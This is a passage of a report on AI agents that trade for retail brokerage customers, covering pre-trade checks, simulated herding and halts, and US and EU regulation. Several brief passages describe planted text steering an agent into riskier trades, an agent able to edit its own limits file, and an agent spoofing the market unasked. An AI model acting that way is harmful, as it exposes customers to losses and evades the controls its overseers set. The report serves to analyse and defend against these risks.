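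For trading, the second criterion helps little, because nobody can undo a filled order. The rules therefore have to sort orders mainly by size and type. A broker might forbid borrowing, allow purchases of up to $20 in a broad index fund, and ask about everything else. Choosing which trades to permit is difficult, because if the list is too short, the customer still faces a stream of prompts, and if it is too long, a harmful trade can go through unseen.

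The protection an approval prompt offers also depends on which software issues it. With a hosted agent at Robinhood, the approval setting belongs to the account. With a connected agent, the prompt may come from the customer's AI application. Claude Code, one of the programs that can connect to Robinhood, has five permission levels, and the loosest has no approval prompts. A customer who chose that level for programming and later connected a brokerage account might not realise that the agent could now trade without approval.

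### Which products the agent may trade

The broker's choice of products can limit losses without relying on the judgement of the model or the customer. If an agent can only buy shares with cash, it can lose no more than the deposit. That protection ends when the broker adds riskier products, as Robinhood did with options. Wang and Saxena note that another broker, tastytrade, accepts agents' orders that combine several options.

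In Wang and Saxena's options example, leaving out the protective contract raised an agent's largest possible loss from $400 to $9,900. The complete trade, called a bull put spread, uses two puts. A put gives its buyer the right to sell a stock at a fixed price. The agent sells a put with a fixed price of $100 and buys a protective one with the same expiry date and a fixed price of $95.

The agent collects a net $1 a share, or $100 for a contract of 100 shares, and keeps all of it if the stock ends at $100 or above. Below $95, the protective put offsets any further loss on the put the agent sold. The table compares this with collecting the same $1 a share without the protective put.

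| Stock price at expiry | Result with both puts | Result without the protective put |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | +$100 | +$100 |
| $97 | −$200 | −$200 |
| $95 | −$400 | −$400 |
| $80 | −$400 | −$1,900 |
| $50 | −$400 | −$4,900 |
| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 |

The two positions give the same result at any price from $95 upwards, so an agent could leave out the protective put for months without any visible harm. In practice, it would collect somewhat more than $1 a share because it wouldn't pay for that put. The extra income would make the largest loss slightly smaller than $9,900, but it would also make the riskier trade look better to an agent that aims for income.

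Several of the account controls would miss the difference. A cap on how much the agent spends per trade would let both orders through, since both bring money in. A customer approving the order would have to notice that one line was missing. Some brokers require a customer who sells a put to hold enough cash to buy the shares. The shares would cost $10,000 here, so that rule would block the single put in an account with $1,700 but not in one with $10,000 or more.

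Wang and Saxena recommend calculating the largest possible loss on the whole position before an order is sent, and blocking the order if that loss exceeds a set limit. This would catch the missing put whether the cause was a planted instruction or an ordinary mistake. A ban on selling unprotected options would also work, but a broker can drop it in its next product update.

People have made this mistake without AI. In 2018, after the price of natural gas jumped 18%, a fund that had sold unprotected options on it told about 290 clients that their money was gone and they might owe their broker more.

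Limiting the largest possible loss doesn't make options safe, because an agent can predict a stock's direction correctly and still lose most of what it paid. Options are expensive before a company reports its results because traders expect the stock price to move a lot. Wang and Saxena describe an agent that buys a 30-day option to purchase a stock at its current price when the option's price implies annual volatility of 80%. If implied volatility drops to 25% after the announcement, the agent loses money unless the stock has risen by more than 8.7%.

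### Checks in the order system

Calculating the largest possible loss is one kind of pre-trade check, an automatic test that can block an order before it reaches the market. Wang and Saxena suggest others, such as refusing any new position larger than 2% of the portfolio or any market order outside normal trading hours. Planted text can't change the result of such a calculation, even if it changes what a model tries to buy. The law already requires similar checks for some automated trading.

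A pre-trade check does not catch a harmful order that stays within its limits, such as an order for shares in the wrong company or a trade on an inside tip. The model cannot switch off checks that run on the broker's system, though the broker can. If the customer's own software does the checking, the limits may be stored in a file on the same computer as the agent, and an agent built for programming might be able to edit that file.

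Software may also lack a limit that its design describes. Wang and Saxena examined the code of seven academic trading agents, and none enforced a stop-loss, a position cap or a drawdown limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss was only a line in a report that the model filled in. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the published code has neither. In FinMem, the programmers had disabled the cautious mode. None of the seven programs sends orders to a broker, so the missing limits are harmless until somebody connects one of the programs to an account.

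Professional firms have made similar mistakes. Wang and Saxena cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which accidentally reactivated old code on one of its servers in August 2012. Customers had placed 212 orders, but within 45 minutes the firm's system sent over 4 million. Knight's controls did not stop the orders before they reached the market, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

### Warnings and automatic exits

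The DX data show that a warning in a prompt can do little compared with an automatic rule. The most promising prompt that Barton and colleagues tried told the model to calculate and state how far a position would be from liquidation before opening it. Agents stated the distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but those positions were no smaller than the others, and 5.8% of them were liquidated, compared with 1.2% of the rest.

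Stating the distance probably didn't cause the extra liquidations. Barton and colleagues think agents tended to state it when they already intended to trade aggressively, so the comparison is not a clean test of the warning. Still, there is no sign in it that the warning made agents more careful. A different prompt that made a general appeal for restraint did seem to improve decisions slightly, but the researchers want to repeat that test before relying on it.

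Automatic exits did better. Barton and colleagues compared the results of the 6,400 closed positions with what they would have earned under a rule, fixed at entry, that closed each position once the price had moved 2% against the agent or 4% in its favour. The rule would have improved the average result by 39 basis points (0.39%). About 60% of the improvement came from the 205 positions that had ended in liquidation, which the rule would have closed much earlier. Without those positions, the average improvement was 16.6 basis points.

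Of the 16 exit rules tested, 11 clearly improved on the agents' own exits, but none made the fleet profitable. The best still lost an average of 9.5 basis points per position, though the margin of error includes a small profit. An automatic exit can limit the damage from a bad trade, but it doesn't improve the agents' predictions.

Automatic rules can also fail for technical reasons. In one 48-hour period, agents opened 35 positions, but 24 had no protective exit because the software had reached its quota of automatic triggers. Barton and colleagues recommend a single order that places both the position and its exit, or neither. They also suggest that the trading tool lower the leverage when prices swing more widely, because the agents did not.

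The researchers also tested a second, smaller AI model that screened orders an agent had written. When it flagged the riskiest tenth of positions, it caught 71 of the 205 liquidations, while a simpler statistical method caught 57. Nearly nine in ten of its flags were false alarms, so it would be better suited to prompting customers to review a trade than to blocking it. The researchers consider this result provisional.

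### Halting hundreds of agents at once

Limits on a single account can't show what happens when many agents sell the same stock. Wang and Saxena therefore added three controls to their simulated market, where 400 agents can crash the price after one false headline.

- **Fast halt.** If the price falls unusually far within a minute, the software freezes all the agents' new orders for ten minutes. It doesn't wait for a model to respond. The threshold is three times the stock's typical one-minute movement in a calm market.
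- **Loss limit.** An agent has to stop trading once its loss exceeds 3% of a full position, or $900 on 300 shares at $100. The researchers combined this with a cap of 300 shares per agent.
- **Second source.** An agent may act on a headline only if another source confirms it, which never happens for the false headline in the simulation.

The first two controls use market prices and the broker's records, so false news cannot affect them directly. The table shows the average largest fall in price when 400 agents traded as DeepSeek did. The sale over ten minutes and the larger outside crash begin without false news.

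| Controls | False headline | Sale over ten minutes | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast halt only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit and position cap only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source only | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast halt, loss limit and position cap | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All controls | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

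With the fast halt, the agents on average added nothing to either price shock, and the average fall after the headline shrank from about 9.6% to 1.1%. Adding the loss limit did not change these averages. The loss limit is slower to help after a headline because agents sell before they have lost anything. With only the loss limit and position cap, the market still crashed in 6% of the headline runs.

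Requiring a second source removed the agents' reaction to the headline but did nothing about falling prices. The requirement also has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. Adding the fast halt and the loss limit prevented all of those crashes.

These results held up well when Wang and Saxena changed the simulation. In 15 versions with different agents, trading speeds and market conditions, the fast halt and loss limit kept the largest fall within 1.1 percentage points of the fall without agents. Agents that decided every 60 seconds had deepened the outside crash to 35.9%, but with the controls the fall was again 9.2%.

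### Why stopping is safer than selling

A stop-loss and a loss limit both take effect at a set loss, but a stop-loss sells the position, while a loss limit leaves it alone and stops further trading. When Wang and Saxena replaced the loss limit with stop-losses at the same 3% threshold, 400 of 450 simulated shocks turned into price collapses of more than 50%.

Suppose all 400 agents bought at $100 and have stop-losses at $97. Once an outside seller pushes the price to $97, the agents start to sell their 120,000 shares. Even if each share sold lowers the price by $0.0004, as in a calm market, selling them all at once would lower it by $48. If the agents bought at different prices, the first sales push the price down to the next agents' thresholds, triggering more sales.

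The fast halt did not prevent this, because stop-loss orders bypassed it. With both the halt and stop-loss orders in place, the outside crash led to a collapse in all 150 runs.

A stop-loss may benefit one customer even if it would be dangerous for everyone to have the same one. In the DX result, a rule that included a stop-loss improved the agents' returns. But Barton and colleagues calculated what each position would have earned at recorded prices, which assumes that the agent's own sale doesn't move the market. That assumption is reasonable for one small account in a busy market, but not for hundreds of accounts selling one thinly traded stock.

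One drawback of a halt is that it may leave the agent holding a stock that ought to fall. Wang and Saxena tested this by cutting the stock's true value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who held their shares. With the fast halt and loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

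The simulation favours holding, however, because its value traders know what the stock is worth and quickly bring the price back to that level. A real company can keep losing value for weeks. A loss limit would then stop the agent from selling, and the customer would have to decide whether to sell. A customer who has stopped paying attention might not decide in time.

### The cost of false halts

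A fast halt sometimes stops agents when nothing is wrong. In the simulated stock, a fall of roughly 15 to 25 cents in a minute triggers it, and two agents that happen to sell at about the same time can cause a fall that size.

| Agents trading as | Halts per calm hour, standard threshold | Halts per calm hour, looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.6 | 0.2 |
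| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Each halt lasts ten minutes, so the Gemini agents could not trade for around 24 minutes of each calm hour. They set off more halts because they often bought after small falls, which moved the price more. The looser threshold, five times the typical one-minute movement instead of three, reduced the number of halts and still kept the fall in each shock within 1.5 percentage points of the result without agents.

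A ten-minute delay hardly matters to a customer who plans to hold shares for years. It matters more for an agent that trades on breaking news or needs to close a leveraged position quickly. Wang and Saxena's halt froze every new order, so a broker that copied it might want to let customers close risky positions by hand. But if hundreds of customers did so at once, they could move the price just as their agents would.

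### What no single broker can see

Every agent in these simulations had the same controls, but customers use agents at many brokers. Suppose four brokers each have 100 agents holding the same thinly traded stock. In the simulation, 100 agents crashed the market after the false headline in 2% of runs, while 400 agents crashed it in every run. Each broker would see only its own 100 customers selling after bad news, which would look harmless.

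A fast halt partly solves this problem because it responds to the market price, which every broker can see. Each broker could stop its own agents without knowing what agents elsewhere were doing. But if only one broker did so, its customers would have to wait while others sold. Waiting is better for them if the news is false and the price recovers, but if the news is true, the first sellers get the best price. A broker may therefore be reluctant to adopt a halt before others do.

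Loss limits have a similar gap. A customer with agents at three brokers and a limit of $500 at each can lose $1,500 before all the agents stop. All three agents might also buy the same stock, leaving the customer with too much money in one company even though each account passes its broker's check on position size.

Manipulation is also harder to spot from within one firm. If an attacker bets against a stock through one broker and then plants a false report, that broker sees an ordinary short sale, and the agents' brokers see ordinary sales after bad news. Options can add another step. The dealers who trade them with customers often buy or sell the stock to balance their own risk, so many agents trading options could move a stock's price without ordering its shares.

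An AI company might see more than any one broker. Since most of the brokers' agent services support Claude, Anthropic could in principle notice if agents at several brokers were preparing to sell the same stock. But Robinhood told its testers that its contract allowed the AI company to use their data only to provide the service to Robinhood. That protects customers' privacy, but it appears to rule out monitoring across brokers. The exchange receives orders from all the brokers, but unless the brokers label them, it can't tell which orders came from AI agents or which models those agents used.

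## United States: which rules apply and who is responsible

No US federal statute or rule deals specifically with AI agents that trade for ordinary customers. Legal duties depend on roles: a broker carries out other people's orders, an investment adviser sells advice, and a trader decides what to buy. Existing law makes a broker responsible for the orders it passes on, even though it may not see what agents at other firms are doing. The SEC regulates all three roles in the stock market and oversees the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body.

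Both regulators apply the same rules to AI as to any other tool. Those rules are hard to apply to a trading agent because it can give advice, decide and place the order within a minute. The company that trained the model, the firm that holds the account and the person who typed the instruction may be separate parties, and each can blame the others when a trade goes wrong.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

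The clearest duty is the broker's duty to check orders before they reach an exchange. The SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in 2010, requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must also reject apparent duplicates and orders whose price or size looks like a mistake. In general the broker itself must control these checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

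Knight Capital's 2012 accident shows why such limits belong outside the trading program. Knight, which executed orders for retail brokers, reused a software switch while preparing for a new stock exchange programme. The switch had once turned on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician then installed the new code on seven servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, customer orders reaching that server turned Power Peg on. It kept sending orders because years earlier Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades.

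Knight traded 397 million shares in 45 minutes. Staff looking for the fault removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to malfunction too. The SEC found that an internal system had sent 97 emails pointing to the error before trading began, but nobody had acted on them. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no automatic control enforced it. The firm lost more than $460 million and paid a $12 million penalty in 2013, in the SEC's first case under the rule.

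The same kind of limit would stop an AI agent that suddenly sent millions of orders, but it does much less to protect a customer whose agent makes small mistakes. Brokers set these limits to protect themselves and the market, and an agent that kept buying $100 of the same stock by mistake might well stay within all of them. The rule binds the firm with access to the exchange, which may be a trading firm that receives the retail broker's orders and need not know that an agent placed them.

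### What a broker owes its customers

Since 2020, Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. According to *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a guide by the law firm Debevoise, a broker must be able to show that it considered the costs, the customer's circumstances and the reasonably available alternatives.

This duty applies only when the broker makes a recommendation. If a customer decides alone to put everything into one biotech stock, the broker has to seek a good price for the order but doesn't have to consider whether the purchase is wise. The duty therefore covers an agent's suggestion only if that suggestion counts as the broker's own recommendation.

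Either way, FINRA's Rule 3110 requires every broker to have a supervisory system that suits its business. A broker must also look into a customer's finances and experience before letting them trade options. In 2021 FINRA ordered Robinhood to pay about $70 million for a range of failures, including its use of software called "option account approval bots" to approve customers for options trading with little human oversight. The approval rule covers the account's owner, so it does not require the broker to check whether the agent understands options.

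States can set a higher standard. Massachusetts requires brokers that give advice to act as fiduciaries, who must put the customer's interests first. The state's highest court upheld the rule in 2023 in a case brought by Robinhood. BCLP's *The United States Supreme Court Should Grant a Writ of Certiorari* recounts the ruling and argues against it. *Why Robinhood Is Not a Fiduciary*, a 2022 note in the Yale Journal on Regulation, also criticised the rule, partly over what triggers it.

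### Who counts as an adviser or a broker

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone in the business of giving advice about securities for compensation. Advisers owe their clients fiduciary duties of care and loyalty, and usually have to register with the SEC or a state. Robo-advisors register as advisers even though a program picks the funds.

Brokers don't need to register as advisers if their advice is only incidental to their brokerage business and they receive no special payment for it. In 2019 the SEC said that advice isn't incidental when the broker has unlimited discretion over a customer's account, meaning it can trade without asking.

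A software company can also legally count as a broker. The Securities Exchange Act defines a broker as someone in the business of "effecting" securities transactions for others. Debevoise thinks this could cover the developer or operator of an agent that helps customers place trades, depending on what the agent does.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

Whether trading counts as illegal market manipulation often depends on intent. Suppose a futures contract trades at $50.00 and an agent is trying to buy 100 contracts for less. It offers to sell 5,000 at $50.05, intending to cancel the offer before it trades. Other traders see what looks like a large increase in supply and lower their prices. The agent buys its 100 contracts at $49.95 and cancels the large offer. This is spoofing, which the Commodity Exchange Act defines as placing a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before it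 trades. The same orders would have been legal if the agent had intended to sell and cancelled because of fresh news.

When a person designs a trading program, prosecutors can look for intent in what that person asked for. In 2015 a jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing after his programmer testified that Coscia had wanted software to "pump" the market. An agent told to "make as much money as you can" might start spoofing without anyone asking for it. *Agents at the Gate* (LexBlog, 2026), an article by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, concludes that it is then unclear who, if anyone, had the required intent. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces the spoofing ban, said in a December 2024 staff advisory that its existing rules apply to AI, but the advisory did not resolve this question.

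The gap is narrower than it looks. A customer who told an agent to place large orders and cancel them would have left written evidence in plain English. One of the CFTC's fraud rules also covers reckless conduct, so a customer who noticed the pattern and let the agent continue could be liable. A broker can break its duty to supervise without intending any manipulation. The hardest case is a customer who gave a vague instruction and never looked at the orders.

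A model may also write down its plan before it trades, which could help investigators work out what happened but would not show that a person intended it. Proving intent is also a problem under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule for securities, which requires intent or, in most courts, recklessness. If an agent finds and trades on an inside tip that its owner never saw, it is hard to say that the owner knowingly did anything wrong.

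### Futures, event contracts and cryptocurrency

The SEC's rules don't cover every market an agent can trade in. The CFTC regulates futures and the exchanges that list event contracts, which typically pay $1 if a specified event happens, such as a recession, and nothing if it doesn't. Some states have gone to court over sports contracts, which they regard as gambling under their own laws.

A contract tied to one company's finances can fall under securities law instead. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) describes options that pay $1 if, for example, a company's reported revenue reaches a set level.

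A single instruction can lead an agent to make trades that fall under both agencies. An agent told to prepare for a weak economy might sell shares, which the SEC oversees, then sell stock-index futures and buy a recession contract, both of which the CFTC oversees. Regulation Best Interest covers securities, so it would not apply to a recommendation to buy only the recession contract. Cryptocurrency complicates this further, because some tokens are securities and others are not. In May 2026 the SEC's chairman was urging Congress to pass the CLARITY Act, a bill to divide oversight of crypto between the two agencies.

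### Three arrangements

How these duties apply depends on who supplies the agent and who uses it.

| Arrangement | Who owes what | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent | The broker must supervise its business and handle orders properly. It must act in the customer's best interest if it makes a recommendation. | Whether the agent's suggestions are the broker's recommendations, and whether trading without approval makes the broker an adviser |
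| Connected agent | The broker has the same duties over orders. The customer answers for the instruction. The AI company has securities-law duties if it counts as a broker or adviser. | Whether the broker owes more because it built the connection, and whether the AI company has to register |
| Adviser using an agent for clients | The adviser owes the client its full fiduciary duties, as it would without AI. | How much a person must check and understand before the agent trades |

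### Is hosting an agent the same as giving advice?

Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice. The company compares getting an agent's suggestions to asking the internet or a friend.

The argument that customers who use an agent still direct their own trading has some merit. Brokers have long offered research and search tools to customers who make their own decisions. With a hosted agent, the customer starts the conversation, chooses the model and can insist on approving each trade. An instruction to buy $200 of Ford stock involves no advice. Robinhood (2023) defended the distinction between self-directed trading and recommendations when state regulators proposed a model rule under which featuring or promoting a security by any means could count as a recommendation. It objected that the change would undermine the exception for customers who direct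 their own trading.

The comparison with a friend is weak when the customer asks an open-ended question. A friend doesn't normally have access to the customer's account or place the order. Robinhood selects the models it offers, connects them to the account, charges for most of them and earns money from the trades. A customer who asks the agent to build a portfolio also leaves the choice of stocks to software the broker supplies.

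In 2001 the NASD, FINRA's predecessor, published guidance on when a broker's online tool makes a recommendation. A tool did so if it took in a customer's age, finances and risk tolerance and then displayed particular securities to buy or sell, but not if it simply let the customer search for stocks by criteria such as price or industry. The SEC kept the established approach when it wrote Regulation Best Interest. Under that approach, whether a message is a recommendation depends on whether it can reasonably be viewed as a "call to action" and how closely it fits the individual customer. A hosted agent that reads a customer's holdings and goals and names five stocks to buy looks much more like the NASD's example of a recommendation than like a stock search.

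This answer is stronger when the customer turns off approval. The software then decides what to buy and buys it, which resembles the discretion that the SEC said in 2019 a broker could not treat as incidental. Robinhood could reply that the customer still has the discretion, because the customer sets the agent's task and can stop it at any time. Neither the SEC nor a court appears to have ruled on this argument.

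Robinhood's position therefore seems sound for simple orders, doubtful when the agent picks the stocks, and weakest when it also buys them without asking. The same agent can do all three in one conversation, so labeling the whole product one way won't settle the question. If the agent's suggestions did count as recommendations, the broker would need a reasonable basis for each. That requirement would be difficult to meet with models that often choose differently when given the same situation twice, as those in the DX Research Group's tests did.

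### Connected agents: whose tool is it?

Robinhood has a better argument that it is not responsible when the customer brings the agent. It did not choose the model, and it may know nothing about the instruction behind an order. A Robinhood spokesperson told Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, that "customers are solely responsible for how the agents are built" and for what the agents do. The spokesperson said this in August, before Robinhood offered its own agents. The claim about how agents are built would make little sense for an agent that Robinhood hosts.

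The broker still built the connection that the agent needs to place orders. According to LexBlog, the legal position is especially difficult for such firms because they offer more than software. Even so, it would be hard to argue that the broker recommended a trade when the suggestion came from a program it had never seen.

The AI company's position is less certain. It charges a subscription, and its model may give detailed advice about securities, so it meets much of the definition of an investment adviser. But it sells a general-purpose tool, so it may not legally be in the business of giving investment advice. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court decided that the publisher of an investment newsletter did not have to register as an adviser because the advice was the same for every reader. That precedent fits poorly if a chatbot has read the customer's balances and tailors its answer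 to them.

A start-up that sells a ready-made stock-trading agent for a monthly fee would have a harder time avoiding registration, because it sells advice. FINRA's *Know the Risks of Auto-Trading Services Offered by Unregistered Entities* warns investors about unregistered outsiders that trade in their brokerage accounts, and advises them to look up a provider's registration and be wary of handing over passwords. MCP connections avoid the need to share passwords, because the customer logs in at the broker, but they don't show whether the company behind an agent is registered.

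LexBlog says the SEC may decide case by case who the adviser is, through enforcement actions that could take years to resolve in court. It compares this with the long dispute over whether developers of cryptocurrency software are liable for how others use it.

### Advisers that use agents for their clients

The law is clearest when a registered adviser uses an agent to manage clients' money. The client hired the adviser, so the adviser is responsible for the result. According to Debevoise, there is no "GenAI made me do it" defence. An adviser that used the same generic prompt for every client would probably breach its duty of care, because it would be ignoring how much risk each client can bear and when each will need the money.

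The adviser also has to be honest about what is doing the trading. Debevoise cites the SEC's case against BlueCrest Capital, a hedge fund manager that did not properly disclose that an algorithm was managing a significant share of clients' money, or that the algorithm was doing worse than its human traders. The case predates agents built on language models, but an adviser that replaced a portfolio manager with such an agent without telling clients would face the same complaint.

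How closely a person has to check the agent's work is less clear. Debevoise recommends that a professional evaluate AI-generated advice before anyone acts on it, and treats a recommendation that nobody understands as a reason to stop. It also acknowledges that the opportunity may pass before the review is finished. An adviser could set strict limits in advance and let the agent trade within them, much as funds already do with older algorithms. It is still an open question whether that satisfies the duty of care when nobody can fully trace the agent's reasoning.

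### Can the broker's terms settle it?

Under Robinhood's disclosures for connected agents, quoted by LexBlog, customers "assume all risk" for the trades. Such terms matter for ordinary losses. If an agent buys a stock as instructed and the price falls, the customer has little to complain about. Sophie Gerber, who runs an Australian regulatory reporting firm, told Adoni that trades are very unlikely to be invalid merely because an agent placed them.

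The terms a customer accepts cannot cancel duties that the law imposes. The Securities Exchange Act voids any agreement to waive compliance with the Act, the SEC's rules or FINRA's. A broker that failed to supervise its business or made an unsuitable recommendation would still be responsible, even if the customer had agreed otherwise.

A customer would still have to prove what happened. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer Adoni interviewed, expects disputes to begin with whether anyone can reconstruct the trade, including the original instruction, the data the agent received, the model version and the controls that applied. Robinhood told Adoni that its support team can review what a customer asked a connected agent to do and what the agent did. But some of the evidence may exist only on the customer's computer or at the AI company.

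Brokers have to keep their business communications, but Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) notes that neither the SEC nor FINRA has said whether these include prompts and a model's answers. Until they clarify this, a broker could follow every record-keeping rule and still be unable to show why an agent bought a stock.

### FINRA's advice on agents

FINRA has suggested that brokers keep such logs. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), published about half a year before Robinhood launched its agents, had a new section on generative AI that mentioned storing prompts and outputs and recording which version of a model a firm used and when. FINRA also warned that agents might act without human approval, exceed their authority, reason in ways that are hard to trace, or pursue badly designed goals. It suggested only that firms "may wish to consider" where to involve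 a person and how to restrict what an agent can do.

FINRA's 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, goes further. According to Almazora, it suggests that firms give agents narrow access, keep detailed logs, make clear who can shut an agent down, and keep agents out of systems for trading, payments and account changes. A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

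The advice about trading systems probably concerns agents that firms use in their own work. The 2026 report addressed "firms exploring and developing AI agents", and Almazora presents the new advice as a continuation of that report, without mentioning agents that customers connect. Read literally, the advice would rule out the products that Robinhood and others sell, but if FINRA had wanted brokers to stop offering agentic accounts, it would presumably have said so directly.

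Hosted agents do not fall clearly on either side of that line, because the customer gives the instructions but the broker supplies the agent and connects it to its own trading system. In Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a FINRA executive listed "trade execution agents" among the types that firms were beginning to explore. The reports describe practices that firms can consider and do not create new rules. A broker that lets an agent trade therefore does not break a rule merely by ignoring this advice, although it would find it harder to argue after an accident that it had not been warned.

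### The SEC's principle and the rule it withdrew

SEC chairman Paul Atkins has so far relied on existing law. In a March 2026 speech, published as *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*, he called the agency's duty to protect investors "technology neutral". In May, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he said that "firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". He added that firms must tell investors how they use those tools, but the SEC would not dictate which models they choose. He was speaking for himself, not the Commission, so the principle guides firms without binding them.

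Holding whoever deployed the tool responsible works well for an adviser using an agent, and fairly well for a hosted agent, which the broker has put in its own app. elmerdata.ai (2026) points out in the blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* that this doesn't settle who is responsible for connected agents. If the broker provides the account, another company provides the model and the customer connects them, any of the three could be the deployer. Atkins promised to consider when software makes someone a broker, but in connection with trading on blockchains.

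In July 2023, under its previous chairman, the SEC proposed that brokers and advisers examine any technology they use to predict or guide investors' behaviour. If the technology put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate or neutralise that effect. Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough. The duty would have applied even where the firm recommended nothing, which would have avoided part of the argument about recommendations.

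A broker that earned more when its hosted agent traded more often would have been an obvious candidate for review under the SEC's proposal. Critics objected that the proposal defined technology broadly enough to include an ordinary spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025, along with 13 others, almost a year before Robinhood's launch. The proposal covered only conflicts of interest, so it would not have stopped an agent from misreading an instruction or acting on a false headline.

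### Thirteen questions from Congress

On 23 June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent Atkins a letter asking him to revisit the issues behind that proposal (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). Its 13 questions include whether the SEC had approved agent trading before brokers launched it, whether a broker's duties change when the customer uses someone else's agent, and when an AI developer must register. The Democrats also asked whether the SEC had studied herding and prompt injection, and whether it has enough authority or needs a new law.

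Seven lawmakers, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, signed the letter. Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) and elmerdata.ai both list eight, probably because the press release, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), also names Brittany Pettersen, whose signature is not on the letter.

The members asked for answers by 31 July. On 13 August elmerdata.ai found no public reply, and none seems to have appeared since. The SEC may have answered privately, and it has no legal duty to answer a letter from members of the minority party.

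In October the SEC (2026) announced its examination priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which include complex products sold to retail investors and "super intelligence". *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026) explains that an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". Examiners don't need a new rule to ask a broker how it supervises its AI agents, though their findings usually stay private.

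The letter may have more influence in 2027, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Foster, Sherman and a third signatory, Stephen Lynch, were the senior Democrats on subcommittees for banks, capital markets and financial technology when they signed it. The new majority can hold hearings and subpoena the answers. A law settling who is responsible for a connected agent would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

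## European, British and Asian rules on automated trading

US law has no special category for an order that a customer's AI agent sends. The European Union, India and China have rules specifically for automated orders, while Britain relies more on licensing and on firms' duties to their customers. The rules on automated orders predate the agents that brokers launched in 2026, so they fit some of those agents badly.

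### When a European order counts as algorithmic

The EU's main law on investment services is MiFID II, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm, with limited or no human intervention, automatically decides such things as whether to place an order, when, at what price and in what quantity. The definition excludes systems that only pass orders to an exchange.

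The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, does not exempt a system from the rules on algorithmic trading because a person approves each trade. According to its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), an algorithm has still chosen part of the order. An algorithm that only tells a trader about an opportunity is exempt, provided the execution isn't algorithmic either. The law firm Macfarlanes calls ESMA's interpretation broad in its commentary *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*.

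Scalable Capital, the Munich bank, requires customers to approve every trade. If a customer tells Claude to buy ten shares of Siemens immediately for no more than €200 each, the customer has set all the parameters and Claude only passes them on. But the bank's product chief, Alexander Seipp, told Hong that a customer could also ask an assistant to find stocks that have fallen for several months in a row and monitor them. The assistant could then prepare an order. If it chooses the timing or the number of shares, the order is algorithmic under ESMA's interpretation, even though the customer approves it.

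### What RTS 6 requires, and of whom

Article 17 of MiFID II requires investment firms that trade algorithmically to notify their regulator and to have controls against faulty orders and market disruption. A technical standard called RTS 6 sets out the details.

- **Testing.** A firm must test each algorithm before using it and again after any material change. Its systems must also cope with twice the peak traffic of the previous six months.
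- **Pre-trade checks.** The firm must block orders that are too large or too far from the market price. It must also limit the number of messages and the number of times a strategy can repeat itself.
- **Kill switch.** The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its open orders at once. A draft of the standard, *RTS 6* (2015), explains that this works only if the firm knows which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order.

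The limit on repetition would stop an agent that mistakenly buys $100 of the same stock every minute. ESMA also expects firms to check the total when a program splits a large order into small ones. It doesn't count a limit as a "hard block" if the trader can override it, so a cap that customers can remove in an app probably wouldn't qualify.

These duties bind investment firms and members of exchanges. MiFID II generally exempts people who trade only their own money, so Scalable's customers don't have to test Claude. It is less clear whether Scalable itself must test it.

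ESMA says that when one market participant's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, the executing firm is trading algorithmically and must comply with RTS 6. If only one of them is an investment firm, that firm is responsible. On this reading, Scalable would be responsible for orders that its customers' agents compose. The bank could reply that ESMA had chains of professional firms in mind, and that the customer chose the model. Seipp told Hong that Scalable has no formal partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. ESMA (2026) describes the briefing as non-binding, and no regulator or court appears to have ruled on a case like this.

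A stricter rule covers direct electronic access, in which a broker lets a client send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's trading code. If the client isn't an investment firm, the broker is solely responsible for compliance. An ordinary retail app doesn't normally count as direct electronic access, because its users can't control the exact fraction of a second when an order reaches the exchange.

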